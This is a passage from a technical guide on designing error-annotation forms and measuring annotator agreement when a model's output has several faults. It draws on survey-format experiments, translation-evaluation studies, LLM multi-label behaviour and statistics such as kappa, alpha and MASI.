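6. Record every step whose repair rescued the run. If there is none, record "none" and the reason, for example that only a combined repair worked or that the agent lacked a tool.

For the lamp run, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Rerun | Successes |
|---|---|
| From step 1, unchanged | 1 of 5 |
| From step 1, with the current policy page | 5 of 5 |
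| From step 3, unchanged | 0 of 5 |
| From step 3, with a comparison against the current policy | 4 of 5 |

The team would record steps 1 and 3. If it has to send the problem to one person first, it can also mark one of the steps as primary and write down the rule it used to choose that step. Five reruns are enough to show a difference as large as this one, but not to decide which of the two repairs is more reliable.

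Reruns require a system that saves its state after each step. Adding this to a second agent framework took Ma and colleagues about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's work. Reruns also require a safe copy of the environment, so that testing a repair doesn't send more emails to real customers. Where a team can't rerun its agents, it should keep the full list of candidates and mark them as untested.

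## Choosing how annotators may answer

Even if a team accepts that failures can have several causes, it still has to design a form for recording them. Five of the six common formats let annotators record both faults in the kettle reply, but annotators, whether human or model, may not record both when they fill in the form.

### Six records of one reply

An annotator who notices both faults in the kettle reply, the unsupported 60-day claim and the missing request for an order number, might leave these records (the severities and the score are invented):

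| Format | Record for the kettle reply | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | Unsupported claim | One decision and a tie-break rule | The second fault |
| Tick all that apply | Unsupported claim; missed instruction | Little more than one category | Categories that annotators skip, since an empty box can mean several things |
| Yes or no for each category | Unsupported claim: yes. Missed instruction: yes | One answer per category | Doubt, since an undecided annotator may answer "yes" |
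| One primary category plus contributing ones | Primary: unsupported claim. Contributing: missed instruction | An extra decision about which is primary | Contributing categories, if that field is optional |
| Severity without categories | "60 days" marked as major, an omission marked as minor, score 40 out of 100 | Marking the text and choosing a score | The kind of error |
| Free text coded later | "Promises 60 days, never asks for the order number" | Writing time and a second round of work | Whatever the annotator leaves out or the coder merges |

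Of these formats, only marked passages and free text usually show whether a response contains two errors or one error that fits two definitions. A team that wants to count distinct errors should therefore ask annotators to mark the faulty words, whatever else is on the form.

Extra questions add relatively little to annotation time when the output is long. Experts who reviewed agent runs for MP-Bench needed about 24 minutes per run, so a dozen yes/no questions would hardly have slowed them down. For a two-sentence reply to a customer, answering the questions could take longer than reading the reply.

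### Ticking a list or answering yes or no

Survey researchers have run many experiments comparing a tick-all list with a separate yes/no question for each item. They call the yes/no format "forced choice" because people have to answer every item. The name is easy to confuse with forced single attribution, which has nearly the opposite effect.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, made 16 such comparisons with students at Washington State University, on topics such as which campus services they used and which sports teams they followed. Students marked an average of 4.1 options on tick-all lists and 5.0 with yes/no questions. The yes/no questions took about two and a half times as long. One question about 14 possible changes to the university's budget took 14 seconds as a list and 55 seconds as yes/no questions.

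Smyth and colleagues think that people often stop working through a list once they have ticked enough to give an acceptable answer. Students who spent longer than average on a list ticked 5.6 options, compared with 3.7 for the others. The faster students favoured options in the first three places over those in the last three in eight of ten tests, while the slower students did so only once.

*Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) reports a British experiment that did not reproduce these details. It asked a sample of the general population about ways to reduce poverty and about what they liked in their neighbourhood. Compared with a check-all list, yes/no questions raised the share of people who chose an item by an average of 25 percentage points for poverty and 23 for neighbourhoods. People who took their time over the poverty list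 chose an average of 3.7 of its eight items, while those with yes/no questions chose 5.3. Faster people did not favour the top half of the list. In follow-up interviews, some people admitted answering "yes" without thinking, and others had picked it because they were undecided and there was no middle option.

The extra "yes" answers that yes/no questions produce could be items that people overlook in a list, or careless agreement. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, tried to separate the two by asking 4,581 US adults about bad experiences, such as treatment for addiction or the loss of a home. They assumed that people are more likely to hide such events than to invent them. Yes/no questions produced figures 8 points higher on average, which they take as evidence of greater accuracy. That argument is weaker for error labels, because an annotator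 has no reason to be embarrassed by a fault in a model's reply. Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, reviewed the available experiments and found that people chose 1.42 times as many items when asked yes/no questions. The few studies that checked answers against the truth were inconclusive.

Yes/no questions and tick-all lists usually rank items in the same order, so Lau and Kennedy conclude that either format will do if only the ranking matters. The gaps between items can still differ greatly. In the British poverty question, 93% of people endorsed job creation and 26% endorsed stronger trade union rights when they answered yes or no to each item. When they ticked items on a list, the figures were 78% and 5%. Job creation was therefore over 3.5 times as popular as stronger union rights in the yes/no format and over 15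 times as popular in the list format. If annotators behave the same way, a tick-all form will make rare error categories look much rarer than they are.

### The same comparison with annotators

Survey respondents mostly describe their own lives and opinions, while annotators judge somebody else's text. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested the formats on annotators. Their 3,000 tweets came from a dataset whose original annotators had to treat hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues considered that rule too restrictive and collected new labels from 917 people, each randomly assigned to one of five forms. One form was a tick-all list, and the other four had a separate question for each category, in different orders.

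| Form | Tweets labelled offensive | Tweets labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate questions (range over four forms) | 54.4–59.0% | 28.2–33.5% |

The list produced the fewest labels in both categories, as in the surveys, but the gap was smaller. Annotators may have stopped after one tick, or seeing both categories side by side may have made them think too hard about the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show which labels were right.

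Kern and colleagues then trained a small language model, BERT, on each set of labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with and without the label, so that guessing scores 50%. For offensive language, the model trained on tick-all labels scored 77.2%, and the other four scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. The tick-all model came last on every test set, so a mismatch between training and test formats doesn't explain its lower score. For hate speech, it scored 69.0%, in the middle of the range. The answer format can thus affect a trained model, but these effects were small and didn't show that any one format was best.

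Two of the forms had annotators judge up to 50 tweets for one category and then go through the same tweets again for the other. Each category received fewer labels when it came second. For offensive language, the share fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it. A team with a long taxonomy can vary the order between annotators so that the same categories don't always come last.

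### Marking errors without naming them

*Error Span Annotation* (ESA; Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) removes error categories from the annotation form. Annotators first mark every faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error, with a special tag for anything the translation leaves out. Then, with the marks in view, they score the segment from 0 to 100. They never have to choose between categories such as mistranslation and terminology, so they need no tie-break rule.

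The researchers compared ESA with MQM, in which annotators also assign each error a category, on English-to-German translations by 12 machine systems and a human translator. The median paragraph took 29 seconds with ESA and 38 with MQM. Averaging each annotator's median gives 34 and 49 seconds. ESA saved roughly a quarter to a third of the time, even though its annotators also had to choose a score. The MQM annotators were trained experts who earned twice as much per hour as the ESA annotators, so an ESA paragraph cost a little over a third as much, with more of the saving coming from the lower wage than from the shorter annotation time.

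ESA, the cheaper method, ranked translation systems as well as MQM did. Each put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier MQM campaign by experts.

The agreement results are harder to interpret. Scores from two groups of ESA annotators had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups of MQM annotators. But one of the MQM groups came from the earlier campaign, which used different software and whose annotators marked more than six times as many errors. In a fairer comparison, the same annotators repeated their work after two months. The usual correlation was then higher for ESA, at 0.40 against 0.19, but a correlation based on the order of the scores was higher for MQM, at 0.21 against 0.15. The evidence that ESA is more consistent is therefore weaker than the evidence that it costs less.

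Single-category labels can also be unstable. In the repeat test, when MQM annotators marked the same place again after two months, they chose the same category only about two-thirds of the time. Some of the changes were probably mistakes, but others may have been switches between two categories that both applied.

To check whether annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked 76% of these planted errors and ESA annotators marked 56%. Yet ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM. ESA annotators must often have noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking the reason. The difference may also reflect the MQM group's training. Kocmi and colleagues accept a loss of detail because they designed ESA to evaluate systems rather than diagnose them.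 They point out that somebody can sort the marked errors into categories later, but a team that plans to do this should expect gaps where annotators left errors unmarked.

### Why language models tend to give one label at a time

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it gives every possible token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

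The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. Suppose a model is labelling the kettle reply, and "unsupported claim" scores 3 points higher than "missed instruction". If no other token is plausible, the first label gets 95% and the second gets 5%, even though both are correct. With a separate yes/no question for each category, both could get 95%.

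Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, examined these probabilities in Llama 3 models on tasks such as naming every emotion in a tweet. The models tended to put almost all the probability on one label, write it down, and then do the same for the next. On the emotion task, the smallest model without further training typically gave its top label only about 40%, but the figure was much closer to 100% in larger models and in models further trained to follow instructions or on labelled examples. A likely reason is that such training rewards a model for predicting the next token in an example. If an example answer reads "anger, sadness", "anger" is the only correct first token, although both emotions are present.

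This doesn't prevent a model from giving several labels, since a suppressed label can still appear at the next step. But a developer can't read the first step's probabilities as a list of probable categories. On the emotion task, models failed to write the second most probable label next in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. When a model didn't write that label next, it usually never wrote it at all. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether the model was about to stop.

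The models gave several labels much more often when more of the ten examples in the prompt had several labels. A developer who illustrates every error category with a single-fault example is therefore likely to get single-fault answers.

Asking about each label separately removes the competition between labels, but the results are mixed. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues found that it raised the F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct labels, from 0.39 to 0.43 on one emotion dataset but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on a dataset about moral values. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compares separate yes/no prompts with a single structured answer that covers all the labels. With each of two small models, the yes/no prompts did better on five of seven labels. The largest gain was 0.05 and the largest loss was 0.02. Separate prompts also require one run per label, so a long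 taxonomy needs many runs.

### Making the model list everything first

The order of the fields matters as well. In *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, Choo and Hong (2026) had two language models sort 1,441 comments from users of a hospital software system into seven domains, such as technology and organisation. In the basic format, the model named a dominant domain and then either an associated one or "none". In the alternative, it first listed every relevant domain and then picked the dominant one from them. The researchers also tested two added instructions, one to look for words such as "because" and "but", which often link two issues, and another to consider each domain in turn.

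| Prompt | Comments with one domain, Magistral | Comments with one domain, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant domain first | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Dominant domain first, both instructions | 79.8% | 22.6% |
| List first | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| List first, both instructions | 19.1% | 0.0% |

The fall from 96% to 19% for Magistral therefore needed the new format and both instructions. The new format changed the order, but its prompt also set a low threshold for including a domain, a relevance of 2 out of 10. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra labels came from listing first and how many from that threshold.

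Choo and Hong measured how often the models gave a second domain, but not whether it was the right one. In a preliminary check of 150 comments, human annotators found a single domain in 16.7% to 41.3% of them. Magistral's single-domain rates of 19.1% and 39.9% both fall within that range, so the check can't show which prompt was better. Even if a model's rate matched the annotators' exactly, the model could have added second labels to the wrong comments. Qwen3's rate of 0% is clearly too low, since the model gave a second domain even to a comment that consisted only of the letters "XAI".

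The kinds of labels Magistral added are another reason for caution. With both instructions in place, the change of format produced about 875 more second labels, and the number naming "organisation" rose by about 665. Staff may have had many organisational problems that the basic format missed. But the model may also have replaced one default answer, "none", with another, "organisation".

A higher rate of second labels proves little about whether they are correct. In the shop example, only 40 of the 100 flawed replies have both faults, so a model that assigns two faults to 80 replies must be wrong about at least 40 of them. To check the extra labels, a team can have people judge a random sample, answering yes or no to each label without knowing which format produced it. The same people should also judge some categories that the model did not assign, or the check will miss faults that the model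 overlooked.

People's reactions to an answer format are a poor guide to a model's. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. A difference between the joint tasks may partly explain this contrast, because people could leave boxes empty on a tick-all list, while the models had to give an explicit answer for each category.

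Putting six tweets in one prompt raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Most models repeated their own labels very consistently when given the same prompt again, so a team has to change the format to see how much the labels depend on it.

### Matching the format to the purpose

If a label only determines who looks at a failure first, one category is enough. The form should state the tie-break rule and include a box for "there is also another problem", so the first team knows to pass the case on. At the shop, whoever corrects the 60-day claim would then know something else is wrong with the reply.

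A shuffled tick-all list will probably show which errors are most common, but yes/no questions are safer for estimating how common each error is, especially the rare ones. The answers should spell out what they mean, such as "Yes, the reply leaves out a required step", because specific wording reduces careless agreement. A "can't tell" option is also useful. When Smyth and colleagues added a neutral answer to their question about sports teams, most people who chose it would otherwise have answered "no".

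A team should also avoid changing the format in the middle of a series. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the share of tweets with a given label was 5% to 25% higher, in relative terms, with separate questions than with a tick-all list. On a monthly chart of error labels, a rise like that would look like the model getting worse.

For diagnosis, the annotator should mark the faulty passage and describe each problem in a separate sentence, particularly while the taxonomy is still changing. A coder can then assign as many categories as apply. This method takes the longest, but the descriptions remain usable if the team later redefines its categories. If the team also needs a primary cause, the annotator should choose it only after listing every problem. Annotators in *Repair or Resample?* worked in that order.

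The right format for training depends on the reward. If each error category has its own detector, the annotator should answer yes or no for every category, so that no detector is trained on boxes left blank. If the reward is a single score for overall quality, an ESA-style form costs less and leaves out only categories that the reward wouldn't use.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each narrow category is impractical when there are hundreds of them. Annotators can instead answer yes or no for each broad group, then tick the narrower categories within the groups that apply. But they may learn that "no" saves them work, as survey respondents do when a "yes" leads to more questions. Asking about all the groups before showing any of the narrower lists makes that shortcut harder to learn.

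Before labelling thousands of outputs, a team can try two suitable formats on the same hundred. A person should then check every label that appears under only one format. If most of these labels are correct, the format with fewer labels is missing real errors. If most are wrong, the other format is adding noise, and the team can avoid the extra time it takes.

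## Measuring agreement when several categories apply

Teams often judge an error-labelling scheme by how often its annotators give the same label. This rate can be misleading when several categories apply but annotators can record only one. Annotators who notice exactly the same faults may choose different labels, which lowers the rate. If they share a tie-break rule, they may agree perfectly while leaving out many of the faults they noticed.

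### Kappa, alpha and distances between sets

Some labels match by luck, so agreement statistics correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who each give one label per item:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree. A_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned categories without reading the items, but used each category as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

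Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average distance between two annotators' labels for the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items. The researcher chooses the distance, which for single categories is normally 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. With sets of labels, this distance ignores partial agreement. If one annotator ticks both faults in the kettle reply and another ticks only "unsupported claim", they agree about one of the two faults, but the distance between their labels is still 1.

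Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced a measure that gives credit for partial matches. It takes the categories that two sets share, as a fraction of all the categories in either set, and multiplies this by a factor m:

$$\text{MASI}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \times m$$

In the usual version, m is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in any other way, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two records of the kettle reply score 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so their distance is 2/3. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) uses this distance in alpha because its annotators could choose several emotions for one utterance.

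*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) examines a simpler option, Hamming distance, which is the share of categories on which two annotators gave different yes/no answers. For the kettle reply, it is 1/2. Hamming distance counts a category that both annotators left out as agreement, whereas MASI ignores it.

### Agreement on the 100 replies

Suppose two annotators label the shop's 100 flawed replies and both notice every fault. As before, 40 replies have only an unsupported claim, 20 have only a missed instruction, and 40 have both. Each annotator must tick exactly one box and picks at random when a reply has both faults.

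They agree on all 60 replies with one fault and, on average, on half of the other 40, which makes 80. Each of them uses "unsupported claim" for 60 replies and "missed instruction" for 40, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.58$$

Other ways of recording the same observations give very different results:

| What the annotators do when both faults are present | Replies with matching records | Chance agreement | Kappa |
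|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks one at random | 80 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One always ticks the upper box, the other the lower | 60 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Both always tick the upper box | 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Both record both faults | 100 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A team that saw 0.58 would probably blame the annotators or the definitions. *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024) notes that Krippendorff set 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable scheme and suggests 0.7 for complex judgements about meaning. The shop's annotators would fall below both thresholds even though they misread none of the replies.

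The case in the third row is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Both annotators follow the order of the list and agree on every reply, but the file shows only 20 missed instructions instead of 60. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a scheme records what went wrong, so the alphas for agent failures in TraceElephant and the kappas for defect types at the German company call for some caution.

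Even when a form allows several causes, an agreement statistic can in effect reduce them to one. In *Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability*, Rosenberg and Binkowski (2004) adapted kappa for emails that could have more than one type, such as question and social chat. According to Menzner and Leidner, this adapted kappa is essentially the kappa that annotators would get if they picked one of their labels at random. It would give the shop's annotators 0.58 even if both had recorded every fault. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations of perfect agreement, it averaged 0.38 when each category applied to 20% of items and 0.04 when each applied to 80%.

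### Choosing and reporting a statistic

Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, consider choosing a distance one of the main obstacles to using alpha on complex labels. With only two categories, the choice matters little. Suppose one annotator records every fault, while the other overlooks the missed instruction in ten of the 40 replies with both faults. Alpha is 0.84 if only identical sets count as agreement, 0.86 with MASI and 0.88 with Hamming distance. Separate kappas, 1.00 for unsupported claims and 0.80 for missed instructions, are more useful here because they show the team which category needs attention.

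The choice of coefficient matters much more with a long taxonomy. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labelled four sentences from news articles with 31 types of bias. Most types didn't apply to most sentences, so the annotators agreed on 91% of the yes/no decisions. A kappa-like coefficient that estimates chance agreement from how often annotators ticked each category gave 0.23. A coefficient that fixes chance agreement at 50% gave 0.83, and AC1, which estimates it in a third way, gave 0.90. With so few ticks, AC1 couldn't have fallen below 0.83, however badly the annotators had disagreed about where to put them.

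Of the 31 types, 20 were never ticked. When Menzner and Leidner removed these, the first coefficient stayed at 0.23, but the other two fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A team should therefore choose its coefficient before seeing the results, and report how often annotators used each category and how well they agreed on it. It should also say whether annotators considered every category, because an unticked box is evidence of agreement only if they did.

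### Disagreement about place and disagreement about kind

Translation annotators can disagree about an error's location as well as its type. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018) includes a Croatian sentence in which two annotators both found a word-order error but marked different words. Statistics that compare annotations word by word count this as disagreement, while those that compare whole sentences count it as agreement.

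Klubička and colleagues measured agreement on whole sentences. Two annotators used a version of MQM to label three systems' translations of the same 100 sentences. Kappa was 0.64 for whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 for the specific categories. It was 0.53 for mistranslation, 0.37 for omission and 0.27 for register (such as a word that is too informal). Earlier MQM work that compared individual words had found kappas of 0.25 to 0.34. Part of that gap probably comes from disagreement about which words an error covers, but the Croatian annotators also discussed difficult sentences with each other, which may have raised their agreement.

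The annotators also had a tie-break rule. If an error seemed to affect both accuracy and fluency, they recorded only accuracy, provided the source text contained the information needed. In one example, a system translated "websites" as a singular noun but left the verb plural. The annotators were supposed to record the mistranslation and ignore the resulting mismatch between noun and verb. An annotator who recorded the mismatch instead would have seen the same problem but lowered agreement on both categories.

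Researchers at Apple published more detailed figures in October 2026. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used translations from English into German and from Chinese into English that people had annotated in three independent rounds. They used F1 scores to compare the errors marked in each round:

| What counts as a match | F1 between human annotators |
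|---|---|
| The marked passages overlap by at least one character | 0.51 |
| They overlap, and both are "mistranslation" | 0.37 |
| They overlap, and both are "omission" | 0.36 |
| They overlap, and both are "awkward" | 0.19 |
| They overlap, and both are "inappropriate for context" | 0.07 |

The scores for individual categories mix disagreement about location with disagreement about category, because a match needs both an overlap and the same category. The two can be partly separated using the F1 of 0.51, which ignores category and means that about half of the marks had no overlapping partner. No single category scored above 0.37, so the combined score for all categories can't be above 0.37. Since 0.37 is 73% of 0.51, at least a quarter of the overlapping marks probably had different categories. This estimate is approximate because the published scores are averages over two language pairs.

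Agreement fell by about 49 points because annotators marked different places, or because one of them marked nothing, and by at least 14 more because they chose different categories. The texts were also long, averaging 144 words in English, so annotators had many chances to overlook something.

The figures don't show how many of the category differences came from forced choices. A word that is inappropriate for its context is often a mistranslation too, and the guideline for these annotations includes the tie-break rule that puts accuracy first. If one annotator follows that rule and another doesn't, they will record different categories. The rule also depends on severity, which annotators often judged differently (F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones).

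Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, suggest both imprecise passages and ambiguous categories as reasons for low agreement on MQM labels. Their annotators had an average kappa of 0.32 for segments and an average alpha of 0.56 for marked passages. Kappa and alpha are different statistics, so we can't tell which reason matters more by comparing these values.

Language models can add disagreement about where an error is simply by reporting its position incorrectly. Almaghout and colleagues asked four models for the positions of the first and last characters of each error. At least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the model had quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead.

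A team can separate the two kinds of disagreement in its own data by pairing the marks that overlap and calculating kappa only for the categories of those pairs. It should report the share of unpaired marks next to that kappa. If most category disagreements involve the same two categories, someone should check whether both applied.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers have long disagreed about what to do when annotators give different labels. Many treat the differences as noise around one correct label. They take a vote among the annotators, or discard or correct doubtful items, because wrong labels can teach a model errors or make a benchmark unreliable.

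Chew and colleagues contrast this with a view they attribute to Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022), among others. On that view, annotators often disagree because a text has several defensible readings, and reducing their labels to one loses information. Plank calls such disagreement "human label variation".

One item in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to each view. Annotators judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When 100 people labelled the same pair of statements in an earlier project, 72 chose "follows", 25 chose "neither" and 3 chose "contradicts". If the minority labels were all mistakes, one would not expect about eight times as many for "neither" as for "contradicts". But in the later study, the annotator who chose "contradicts" withdrew that label on review, so a developer who kept every label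 would have kept a mistake.

The shop's annotators don't fit either view, because they differ only in which of two correct labels they record. A vote would discard one of those labels. Keeping an even split would preserve both, but the same split could come from people who saw one fault and disagreed about what to call it. If everyone follows the order of the list, they all record the same label and there is no split to keep.

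Some evidence suggests that the form used to collect judgments can affect which items seem ambiguous. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people judge model replies to 720 prompts. They rated each reply from 1 to 5, and at another time chose the better of two replies and said by how much. Agreement was similar for the ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.48) and the choices (0.43), but only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement under one form also did so under the other. Each person used each form once, so some of the change may come from people being inconsistent from one day to the next. The study also compared ratings with preferences, so it did not test the effect of allowing more than one error label.

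### How VariErr separates mistakes from variation

For VariErr, four people labelled 500 pairs of statements. They could choose more than one label per pair, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

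In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", one chose "follows" and one chose "contradicts". The last two later rejected their own reasons, so only "neither" remained. But two of the other annotators accepted the reason for "contradicts", so the researchers would have kept that label if they had relied on peers' judgments.

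| Labels counted | Different labels, all items | Labels per item | Alpha with MASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that an author still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that most peers accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 labels, 129 (15%) were errors by the researchers' definition. Removing them left an average of 1.50 labels per item, so a good deal of variation survived the annotators' review of their own labels. The researchers chose pairs that had already caused disagreement, so the 15% isn't a general error rate. They also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. That figure presumably includes items where an annotator rejected a reason but the label survived, since 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items.

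The rise in alpha to 0.69 is partly a result of the procedure, because removing labels that other annotators reject raises agreement. Self-review can fail differently, because an annotator who misunderstands a definition the same way both times will accept the same wrong label again. A team should therefore look at the results of both self-review and peer review.

Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to test their measurement model, including the version in which the true label may differ between annotators. The results depended heavily on what counted as an error:

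- When an error meant departing from the consensus label, differences between items were larger than differences between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, although the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves.
- When an error meant rejecting one's own earlier reason, nearly all of the difference was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items). Annotators were less likely to reject their own reasons on ambiguous items.

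Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits several legitimate readings better than a single truth, but they warn that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. With only four annotators, these explanations are hard to tell apart.

The model would misattribute the disagreements in the shop's labels. If annotators pick at random, all the disagreements fall on the 40 replies with both faults, so those replies would look difficult. A habit of always ticking the same box would again look like a personal tendency. Chew and colleagues recommend clearer items and instructions for difficult cases, and keeping both perspectives when differences between people last, but neither remedy lets annotators mark both faults.

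### A re-annotation test

A team can find out why its annotators disagree by having them label some of the same items again. The test proposed here combines methods that researchers have used separately. It takes the comparison of two forms from Dsouza and Kovatchev and the anonymous review of reasons from VariErr. The last step adapts an idea from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026). In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, they give a model's instructions to new human annotators to estimate how much of the model's error comes from the task itself.

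1. Select every item on which two annotators disagreed and about as many on which they agreed. In the random-choice example, 20 of the 80 replies with matching labels contain both faults. If the annotators share a list-order rule, all of the replies with both faults are among the matches.
2. After a few weeks, have the same two people label half of these items with the old form and half with a yes/no question for each category. For each "yes", they mark the passage and write a one-sentence reason. Later, they swap halves.
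3. Show both annotators all the reasons, without names, and have them accept or reject each one.
4. Give the items still in dispute to two new annotators, with the same definitions and the yes/no form.

Reusing the old form shows how often people change their answers when nothing else has changed. The new annotators need the yes/no form because the old one would also force them to choose a single cause, and the team could mistake the resulting disagreement for ambiguity in the task.

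| Cause of the disagreement | Old form again | Yes/no questions | Review of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Annotators switch between two categories or repeat a habit | Both say "yes" to both categories | Both accept both reasons |
| Vague definition | Each mostly repeats their own choice | They still differ, usually over the same few categories | Each defends their own reading, and the new annotators also split |
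| Carelessness | Answers change without a clear pattern | Many of the original disagreements disappear | Annotators withdraw their own labels or accept a fault they had missed |

Where the cause is a forced choice, the marked passages also help to tell two errors from one error that fits both definitions.

Suppose the shop tests its 20 disagreements. In 14 of them, both annotators now record both faults. In four, they still disagree about whether an instruction applied, and in two, someone withdraws a label. The shop should change the form first, then rewrite the definition of a missed instruction. Retraining the annotators would have addressed only two of the 20 cases. These shares are rough because the sample is small, and 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 48% to 85%. The answers for these cases and for the matching items can later help the shop estimate how many faults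 the old form hid.

Careless "yes" answers would look like the effect of a forced choice. The team can check for them by including replies known to have only one fault. If annotators often say "yes" to both categories for these replies, the test will overstate the effect of the form.

It can also be hard to tell whether people disagree because a definition is vague or because their standards differ. The team can rewrite the definition and try it on new items. If agreement improves, the wording was probably the cause. If the same people still disagree and can explain why, the team has to choose one standard or keep both labels.

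## Estimating what a forced choice removed from the data

A team with thousands of single-choice labels can't tell from those labels alone how many faults they leave out, because very different mixtures of faults can produce the same totals. Guerdan and colleagues use a model to identify the missing information, which a few hundred complete labels can often supply.

### How a response set becomes one tick

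The model describes one item and a population of annotators. Each annotator has a response set, meaning all the options they consider reasonable, but the form accepts only one. The model has three parts:

- θ (theta) is the distribution of response sets. It has one entry for each possible set, and the entries add up to 1.
- F describes how people pick from a set. It is a table with a row for each option and a column for each response set. An entry is the probability that an annotator with that set ticks that option. Each column adds up to 1, and an entry is 0 if the option isn't in the set.
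- O is the distribution of recorded choices, with one entry for each option.

If annotators make no mistakes, the three are related by

$$O = F\theta$$

The shop's form has two options, an unsupported claim (U) and a missed instruction (M). Every reply in the file is flawed, so there are three possible response sets: U alone, M alone, and both. If f is the probability that an annotator who has noticed both faults ticks U, the equation becomes

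$$\begin{pmatrix} O_U \\ O_M \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_U \\ \theta_M \\ \theta_{UM} \end{pmatrix}$$

To use it on the shop's 100 replies, we can let θ stand for shares of replies instead of shares of annotators. The entries are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and f is the average over the 40 replies with both faults. As before, the true rates are 80% for unsupported claims and 60% for missed instructions. The recorded rates depend on f:

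| What annotators do when both faults are present | f | Recorded as U | Recorded as M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tick the upper box (list order) | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Pick at random | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| Always tick the lower box | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The form hides 40 faults in every row. The annotators' habit only decides which category loses them.

The full model also covers mistakes by adding a second table, E, which gives the probability that an annotator who would endorse one response set after careful reading ends up with another. Guerdan and colleagues assume that neither the mistakes nor the picks depend on the annotator, given the item and the response set. That is doubtful for picks, since one person may follow the list while another chooses the more serious fault. An average F can still describe the totals, but it will change whenever the mix of annotators changes.

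### Several explanations for the same totals

Suppose a new manager at the shop sees only the totals from random picking, 60 unsupported claims and 40 missed instructions. At least three explanations fit them:

| U only | M only | Both | f | True rate of U | True rate of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | Any value | 60% | 40% |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |

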